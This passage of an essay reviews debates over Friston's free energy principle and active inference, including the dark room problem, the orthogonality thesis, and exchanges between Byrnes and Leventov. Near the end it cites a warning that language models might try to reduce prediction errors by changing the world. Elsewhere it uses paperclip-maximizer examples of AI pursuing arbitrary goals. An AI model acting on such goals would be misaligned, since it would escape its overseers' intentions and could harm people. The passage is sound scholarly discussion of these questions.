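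Sennesh gave a better answer, pointing out that surprise depends on the agent's generative model, not on how monotonous its sensations are. If the model gives light a probability of 0.7 and darkness 0.3, every moment in the dark has a surprise of 1.20, compared with 0.36 in the light. This keeps the agent out of the dark room only if its model stays fixed, since an agent that learned from a long stay would come to expect darkness. Sennesh therefore argued that the predictions that matter are about the inside of the body. Evolution has set the states the organs should be in, and the brain can revise these predictions only a little. Someone in a dark room soon gets surprising signals from their organs, even though they see nothing surprising.

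He included arousal, the body's readiness for action, among these internal states. Drawing on the work of one of his advisers, he said that young and healthy people like being in high-arousal states, which is why they enjoy sport and sex, while older people prefer to sit on the porch with a drink. This answers much of Alexander's rejoinder, because a day in bed would take a healthy twenty-year-old away from the state their body predicts. But the explanation now depends almost entirely on the list of bodily targets. A biologist could call these targets drives and make the same predictions, which is close to Schwarz's point about pizza and the source of goals.

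Friston's own demonstration has the same feature. In the paper jamii had found, a simulated car has to climb out of a valley, and jamii noted that it does not stay at the bottom, as the dark room argument would suggest. Sennesh called the demonstration "downright cheating". Friston first exposes the car to the correct route and lets it learn to expect that route. He then switches off its learning, so the car can reduce free energy only by acting, and it climbs out by following the route it expects.

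Fixed expectations also cause problems. Junker and colleagues describe an objection by the philosopher Colin Klein about someone who predicts that they drink water when they are thirsty. This person must keep the prediction even after a long spell without water, because otherwise it would stop driving them to drink, but they should abandon it if they learn that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include exceptions, but it would need an enormous number of them. A person whose desires are separate from their beliefs can keep all their other beliefs and want bottled water instead.

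Sennesh also tried to solve the dark room problem without bodily goals. He suggested that the brain has to model the distant causes of its sensations, and a closed room hides those causes. Someone inside can't predict when there might be a knock at the door, for example. If the brain's model always allows for causes it has not yet met, some uncertainty will always remain, and the agent will want to "explore and control as much of the world as possible", without limit. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that this agent would be minimizing something other than the error in its sense data. He added that people are inconsistent, since they happily fool their senses with diet soda but will pay for a genuine Rembrandt. Sennesh replied that he had mainly wanted to show how radically the result changes with the modelling assumptions. He did show this, but it hardly helps Friston, because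 if an agent would stay in bed under one set of assumptions and try to control the world under another, we can't predict which it will do just from knowing that it minimizes surprise.

### Would it disprove the orthogonality thesis?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had defended the orthogonality thesis in print, answered no to Alexander's closing question. He noted that the free energy principle can explain both a behaviour and its opposite, such as punching someone or holding back, or building paperclips or not. He did not think this made the principle empty. Weather forecasting can predict either sunshine or snow because it takes in measurements of pressure and wind. The free energy principle also needs inputs to predict an action, and preferences seem to be suitable ones.

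Christiano's formula supports Armstrong. Anyone who can write down a bounded utility function for paperclips can turn it into a distribution and give it to an active inference agent as its preferred outcomes. The agent's goal would be paperclips from the start, so nobody would have to add that goal later "as a hack". The temperature problem might make the agent unusually willing to take risks with its paperclips, but it would not change the agent's goal.

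A commenter called Shannon also said no, partly because the principle only describes behaviour and partly because it applies to living things that evolved, not computers. The second reason is weak, since Friston had extended his claim to any system that persists. Gordon Worley answered "kinda no", because he thought that intelligence and goals might be linked in simple minds and that the orthogonality thesis holds only for minds above some threshold of generality. Minimizing free energy might be one of the low-level aims that every general intelligence shares. But such aims would not constrain an agent's other goals enough to rule out dangerous ones, so we would have the same reasons to worry even if Alexander were right that making paperclips would come second to minimizing free energy.

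Others later argued that predictive processing does link intelligence to particular goals. *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (Ratoff, 2021) gives several reasons to expect that any future general AI will have a predictive processing architecture: we might choose that architecture, it might be the easiest to build, or it might be the only one that works. Ratoff claims that such an AI would come to value humanity and avoid harming people, whatever its initial motivations, so it would pose little threat.

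In his reply, Beren Millidge, a researcher who has worked on active inference, takes the argument to be that a predictive agent tries to make its observations and actions fit what it has learned from human behaviour, which is mostly moral and rarely involves taking over the world. He accepts that an agent built only to do this would probably be safe. But he thinks it would also be nearly useless, because it would act like an average human, and people want superintelligent machines to do what humans cannot. A predictive processing architecture also doesn't guarantee this behaviour, because it reduces errors between two things that its designers choose. An agent that compares predicted with actual sensations becomes an imitator, but one that compares the present state of the world with a desired state can pursue any goal the designers like. Millidge says that engineers who use predictive processing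 for control already use the second comparison.

Millidge may concede too much about the imitator. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Noor Sajid and others in which agents learned their preferences from how often they observed each outcome. When these agents met obstacles more often than the goal, they learned to prefer the obstacles. An AI that acquired its values this way would prefer whatever was common in its experience, so Ratoff's argument works only if what is common is also good.

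The distinction between optimistic and preference predictive processing explains much of this disagreement. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "Any values can go with any credences", which is close to the orthogonality thesis. Preference models are consistent with this, because learning about the world doesn't change which outcomes the agent prefers. In an optimistic model, a single set of predictions serves as both beliefs and desires, so evidence about the world might change what the agent wants. Alexander's question is serious only for minds of that kind, which the free energy principle does not require. If the principle is only the claim that a persisting system can be redescribed as minimizing free energy, it places no limit on the mechanisms inside, which may include desires.

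A later LessWrong post argued more directly against orthogonality. It proposed that a brain could learn abstract concepts by using several crude signals as "checksums" on one another, and claimed in passing that a predictive processor cannot have just any final goal, because every goal must in some sense minimize surprise. It also explained gambling and novelty-seeking by saying that the human brain is not a pure predictive processor, since dopamine also reinforces behaviour that evolution favoured. A reader objected, much as Christiano had, that adjusting a network to reduce surprise does not make it plan to reduce future surprise. Language models learn by predicting text, but this training does not reward them for making the world's text easier to predict.

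The author fell back on the narrower claim that nobody can train a network to maximize its own error function, because this would be a logical contradiction. The reader accepted that the most sweeping versions of the orthogonality thesis have exceptions. But this constraint applies equally to stupid and intelligent agents, so it gives no reason to expect more intelligent agents to have better goals.

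## Since late 2018: free energy in arguments about agency and alignment

Later writers on agency and AI alignment returned to most of Alexander's questions, but few refer to his essay. The clearest citation is in AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference* (2020), which cites the LessWrong copy of the essay and Schwarz's post as evidence that Friston's ideas have confused people in AI and neuroscience. Goertzel adds that he shares some of the confusion.

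Other writers link to different posts by Alexander. In a December 2018 LessWrong post arguing about predictive processing, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit linked Alexander's review of *Surfing Uncertainty*, a book on the subject by the philosopher Andy Clark. Asked by a reader whether he had read anything else, Kulveit said he had read the book and a number of papers, but that linking the review "seemed more useful than linking amazon". He mentioned the review again on a podcast, AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). Richard Ngo, whose 2025 proposal about agency is discussed below, links Alexander's piece on perceptual control, an older theory in which behaviour serves to keep perceptions at set values. So some of the influence one might credit to the Friston essay probably belongs to these other posts.

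Goertzel cites Alexander and also argues that if agents really acted to minimize surprise, intelligent ones would keep looking for simpler surroundings, whereas people also want novelty and challenge. He thinks Friston attends too much to the states a system ends up in and too little to the paths it takes. Under his own rule, an agent picks the action whose predicted paths come closest to the distribution of paths its goals imply. This is close to Schwarz's repair, extended to whole histories. If the agent measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Goertzel suggests it could, it may also choose a less reliable action because its outcomes are more random, as in vV_Vv's example.

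### Where motives come from

Kulveit wanted to know what an AI would have to be aligned with to be aligned with a human. He started from the view that the brain predicts its input through layers of models, and added active inference to account for action. He thought this still left motivation unexplained. He gave only a 10% chance that Friston's appeal to the states typical of an animal's species was the complete explanation.

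He suggested that evolution had inserted goal-directed parts into the predictive machinery. Because these parts sit deep in its layers, they track abstract internal variables rather than people or objects. Each has its own goal and competes with the others for control, and some may be sophisticated enough to model their rivals. This would explain why people work against themselves, for example by setting an alarm at night and switching it off in the morning. It would also make people's values hard to infer, since an AI that watched someone do this and attributed a single goal to them would be wrong about both of the competing parts.

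Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, agreed that human values are hard to infer but didn't think predictive processing showed this. He had seen several ways of extending the theory to action. Some had serious problems that didn't resemble human irrationality, and at least one could reproduce expected utility maximization perfectly. In his view, then, if theorists struggle to fit goals into the framework, that isn't evidence that humans lack clear goals, and the choice between the two formalisms is "more a question of theoretical taste".

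Kulveit was 95% confident in predictive processing as an account of perception, but only 60% confident in active inference as a basic design principle of the brain. His boldest prediction from it was that people are biased towards actions that prove their models right, even when those actions harm them. Demski replied that social animals have another reason to do this, because being seen to be right is useful. He proposed testing non-social animals. In his example, an animal tries to raise its paw as high as it can while false feedback makes it think the paw is lower than it is. When the feedback becomes accurate, an animal that wanted to confirm its predictions might lower its paw to where it had believed the paw was. Demski admitted that the result would be hard to interpret, because an animal that learns it is doing well may simply try less hard.

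Demski's other objection was about curiosity. He cited work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau comparing an agent that seeks accurate predictions with one that seeks knowledge. The two agents have exactly opposite utility functions. The first gathers some information but eventually tries to shut out anything new, while the second keeps trying new things forever, which seemed to him much more human. Animals tend to stay in familiar places, but he thought this was because they had already learned where the rewards were.

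The planning models of Friston's group avoid the simplest form of this objection, since expected free energy rewards an agent for what it expects to learn. But Beren Millidge and two colleagues found in 2020 that this reward doesn't follow from minimizing free energy over time. When they extended variational free energy to future observations in what they considered the natural way, the result discouraged exploration. Expected free energy differs from it by a term that rewards information. This supports Demski, since it means that active inference agents are curious only because someone chose a formula that rewards curiosity.

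### Is an empty principle useful?

The fullest criticism from within the alignment community is *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023). Steven Byrnes studies the brain because he wants to make brain-like AI safe. He agrees with Friston's admirers that the cortex has a generative model, makes explicit predictions with it and learns from its errors. But he rejects the principle as a theory of the whole brain, which would include even the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate.

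Friston agrees that the principle cannot be falsified. Byrnes points out that the same is true of any mathematical theorem, so he asks whether the principle is useful. His example of a useful theorem is Noether's, which links every symmetry in the laws of physics to a conservation law. Anyone proving from scratch that an isolated molecule conserves angular momentum would more or less prove Noether's theorem along the way. Byrnes has never seen a concrete claim about how the brain works that leads back to free energy in this way. People understood learning from prediction errors before Friston's principle existed and can still explain it without mentioning free energy.

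He also offers a test for any claim that the principle implies some fact about organisms: whether the claim has to be true of the simplest thing that keeps itself intact. Papers on free energy often state, for instance, that an agent learns a model of its environment in order to minimize free energy. In the comments, Byrnes imagined an organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings and so had nothing to learn. The principle would apply to that organism as much as to us, so the principle can't be what makes animals learn.

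A commenter objected that the laws of physics also apply to everything, and nobody considers them useless for that reason. Byrnes answered that the laws of physics, together with a starting state, determine everything that happens next, whereas knowing that something keeps itself intact rules out very little. For example, it doesn't settle whether that thing will turn on the light in a dark room.

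In *The math is not the territory* (2021), the philosopher Mel Andrews had already accepted that the principle is empty but denied that this is a fault. Andrews separates the structure of a scientific model, which is only mathematics, from the interpretation that connects it to the world. For example, in 1910 Alfred Lotka wrote a pair of equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic when the First World War interrupted fishing. It makes no sense to ask whether the equations themselves are true, since they describe chemicals under one interpretation and fish under the other. Andrews thinks "the free energy principle" should refer only to the mathematics, and that scientists should test each model built with it separately. This would explain how people can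 use the same principle to argue both that the mind is entirely in the brain and that it extends beyond it.

Andrews and Byrnes therefore agree that the principle has no empirical content, but differ on whether it is worth using. Ecologists kept Volterra's fish equations because they explained something puzzling, which suggests that Friston's mathematics needs similar successes. It also has competitors. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) starts from an equation that biologists use to break down evolutionary change, and derives from it the balance between accuracy and complexity that Friston finds in free energy. In the rain example, raising the belief in rain from 0.30 to 0.66 increases accuracy, the fit to the wet ground, by 0.54 and complexity, the departure from the prior, by 0.27, so free energy falls by 0.27. The paper describes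 its derivation as more transparent than the analogy with free energy.

Roman Leventov, who has written about alignment from an active inference perspective, answered Byrnes point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (Leventov, 2023). He argues that the framework's generality is valuable because nobody knew what architecture the first artificial general intelligence would have, so alignment researchers needed concepts that would apply to any architecture. He thinks active inference provides such concepts. For example, it treats goals as beliefs about the future.

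Leventov also concedes that active inference is "merely inspired by" the free energy principle, not derived from it. As he understands the principle, it concerns only a system's beliefs about the present. Active inference adds beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing actions, and he says that much of the literature "papers over" this step. If he is right, a proof of the principle would give us no reason to believe active inference. Active inference could also succeed as a theory of agents even if Byrnes is right that the principle is useless.

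### Thermostats, lizards and neurons in a dish

Byrnes tests the usefulness of active inference with a quiz about a thermostat. The questions cover what happens if its spring is sticky, if two thermostats control one heater that runs only when both call for heat (or when either does), and if the heater can switch on only once an hour.

These questions are easy for anyone who thinks of a thermostat as a feedback system. A sticky spring makes the temperature swing more widely. If the thermostats are set to 18 and 20 degrees, the heater will come on below 18 if it takes both to turn it on, and below 20 if it takes only one. If the heater can start only once an hour, the room may get quite cold between starts. One can also describe the system as "predicting" a constant temperature and making its prediction come true, but Byrnes doubts that anyone would answer the quiz that way, including the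 scientists who have published such descriptions.

Leventov replied that control theory works well for machines that people design but is incomplete for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. In the comments he agreed that calling a thermostat an active inference agent is unhelpful, but maintained that it isn't wrong, because the active inference description is just more general. Calling a square a rectangle is likewise correct but doesn't give enough information to draw it.

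Byrnes makes the same point with a lizard that moves to warm places when cold and to cool places when hot. He supposes that its brain does this by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. Leventov objected that imposing this algorithm on the lizard was no more justified than imposing active inference. Byrnes had meant it as an assumption of the example, and in June 2026 he revised the post to say that the lizard's brain follows a standard reinforcement learning algorithm step by step. Leventov had already accepted that describing the algorithm is more precise in such a case, but he still thought active inference offered concepts that would also apply to systems without rewards.

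Leventov cited DishBrain, an experiment that Brett Kagan and colleagues published in 2022, as an example of a finding that is hard to understand without free energy. They grew human and rodent neurons on a grid of electrodes connected to a simulated game of *Pong*. The neurons received predictable stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed. Kagan's group reported that the cultures improved within five minutes and that the controls did not, as one would expect if neurons reorganise themselves to avoid unpredictable input.

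Byrnes suspected that the neurons had not learned the game and that selective analysis had produced the result. He noted that the two kinds of stimulation also differed in voltage and frequency, so even if the neurons had learned the game, unpredictability might not have been the cause. He added that a dish of neurons lacks the brain's wiring, and compared the experiment to taking a car apart, shaking the pieces in a dumpster and seeing whether it drives.

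His best objection is that the experiment conflicts with the usual defence against the dark room problem, which is that hunger and thirst count as surprising. DishBrain is supposed to show that neurons avoid input that is literally hard to predict. If "surprise" means only this unpredictability, the dark room is a problem again, and if it includes unmet bodily needs, the experiment provides no evidence for the theory.

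### Wanting without expecting

Byrnes also complains that Friston's followers use "prediction" for two things that have little in common. A weather forecasting computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one, and its designers correct it when the two differ. A thermostat "predicts" the temperature only in the sense of keeping it steady. Friston is open about this difference, and in *The Physics of ‘As If’* he points out how often the literature on the principle uses phrases like "as if" and "appears to". But readers can easily lose sight of these qualifications when the same paper also discusses brains, which also make real predictions.

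The difference matters for learning because a forecaster can see from the weather what a failed forecast should have been, while an agent whose action fails has to try others to find out what would have worked. Byrnes concludes that the brain must use different algorithms for the two tasks, even if one equation covers both. Leventov answers that animals perceive in order to act, so we should also study how the two algorithms work together. That seems right, but it is compatible with Byrnes's point, since two algorithms can work together and still be different.

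In December 2024 Byrnes added an objection he considers plain common sense, that wanting something is different from expecting it. Someone with a lottery ticket wants to win but doesn't expect to, and someone in a dentist's chair expects an injection but doesn't want one. Byrnes thought this distinction was deeply incompatible with the foundations of active inference, and said he had never seen anyone deal with it in a way that made sense to him.

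The objection is decisive against optimistic predictive processing. The planning models avoid it by storing preferences separately, but this abandons the idea that made the theory seem so radical to Alexander, that wanting is a kind of expecting.

Byrnes insisted on the separation because an AI whose desires influence its beliefs will be prone to wishful thinking. He remarked that he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a lot of cash, and he thinks the brain avoids such mistakes by updating beliefs and plans in different ways. In his view, people who combine the two in one framework make the problem worse and harder for themselves to notice.

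### What counts as an agent

Jeff Beck, a commenter on Byrnes's post, defended the principle by arguing that its real purpose was to define an agent in terms of physics, and that definitions are supposed to be tautologies. He suggested that our everyday ideas of belief and agency might turn out to be inconsistent when someone tries to state them exactly. This had happened with sets, where mathematicians took it for granted that any property defines a set until Russell's paradox showed that this leads to contradictions.

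Beck considered reinforcement learning a poor source of definitions because it describes an agent by its beliefs and rewards, which can't be separated by observing behaviour alone. For example, one person might think the chance of rain is 0.3 and count getting wet as a loss of 2, while another thinks the chance is 0.1 and counts getting wet as a loss of 6. Both expect a loss of 0.6 from going without an umbrella, so if carrying one counts as a loss of 1, both will leave it at home. Beck preferred to define an agent by the statistics of its boundary, meaning how often each combination of observation and action occurs there.

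This avoids having to separate beliefs from rewards, but sometimes we need to. If a forecast convinced both people that the chance of rain was 0.3, the first would still leave the umbrella and the second, now expecting a loss of 1.8, would take it. We couldn't learn about this difference from statistics on mornings without a forecast. Byrnes replied that he doesn't need a definition of agency, because someone who understands a robot's algorithm well enough can work out what it will do. He said he would be interested in a definition that counted him as an agent and excluded rocks and flames, but doubted that the principle would provide one.

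Beck's definition also depends on Markov blankets, which other critics have attacked. The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are sets of variables in a statistician's model that make other variables independent of each other, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and the world. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist. Another commenter on Byrnes's post defended the principle by citing a result that almost any sufficiently complex system will have a Markov blanket in the appropriate sense. That result helps to show that the principle applies widely, but it makes the blanket less useful for telling agents from everything else. According to New Books Network's summary of *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave finds the framework inadequate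 even for explaining living things.

Beck thought his definition could make AI safer. Engineers would record how people act in some area and what results, then train an AI to reproduce both. Next, they could train it to bring about slightly better outcomes while taking each kind of action as often as people do, which would keep it from doing anything drastic. Byrnes objected that most important human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and that an AI that invents something new will produce outcomes that aren't in the records. The restriction on actions also limits the AI less than it seems to, because a programmer can write a completely different program by typing the same keys equally often in a different order.

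### Active inference as a theory of AI agents

Interest in active inference has survived these criticisms. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *free energy principle* contrasts it with theories in which agents maximize reward or utility, and suggests viewing alignment as the problem of building ecosystems of collective intelligence. In 2025 the AI researcher Ngo, who was looking for a theory that applied to agents at every scale, named active inference and expected utility maximization as the two best available theories of agency. He thought active inference lacked an account of conflict between goals.

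The thermostats show what such an account would have to explain. When two of them control one heater, the wiring determines whether the higher or the lower setting prevails. Similarly, the designer of a standard active inference model combines all the agent's goals into its preferences before it starts, so no conflict between them remains. Kulveit had tried to provide such an account in 2018 with his competing sub-agents, but he described them only in outline. Demski was less worried than either of them that a mind might be a collection of agents, each with its own utility function. He thought aligning an AI with such a mind would not be too hard, provided that someone could find a fair way to divide the benefits among the agents.

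Kulveit returned to active inference in a 2023 paper with Clem von Stengel and Leventov, which describes language models as atypical active inference agents. A language model predicts text, and what it writes affects the world. The three argued that language models fit the theory except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. They expected this loop to close soon, and warned that models might then become more self-aware and try to reduce their prediction errors by changing the world.

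Models that run commands and read the output now have such a loop within a task. This doesn't show that they will act to make the world more predictable, and training on text prediction alone gives them no incentive to. The warning would come true only if the effects of a model's actions fed back into its training in a way that rewarded predictability. A model trained to complete tasks is rewarded for completing them, even when the results are surprising.

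*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) takes a stricter view of what an agent is. It argues that a system is governed by the relevant kind of objective, a version of maximum entropy, only if the physical processes in its hardware directly carry out its thinking. In such a system, the software cannot outlast the hardware. The paper treats the brain as an analog computer of this sort and contrasts true agents with digital simulations of them, for which it argues that value alignment is a different question. Even if it is right about true agency, people would still need to control what the simulations do, because a program on an ordinary chip that only simulates wanting paperclips can still order steel to make them.
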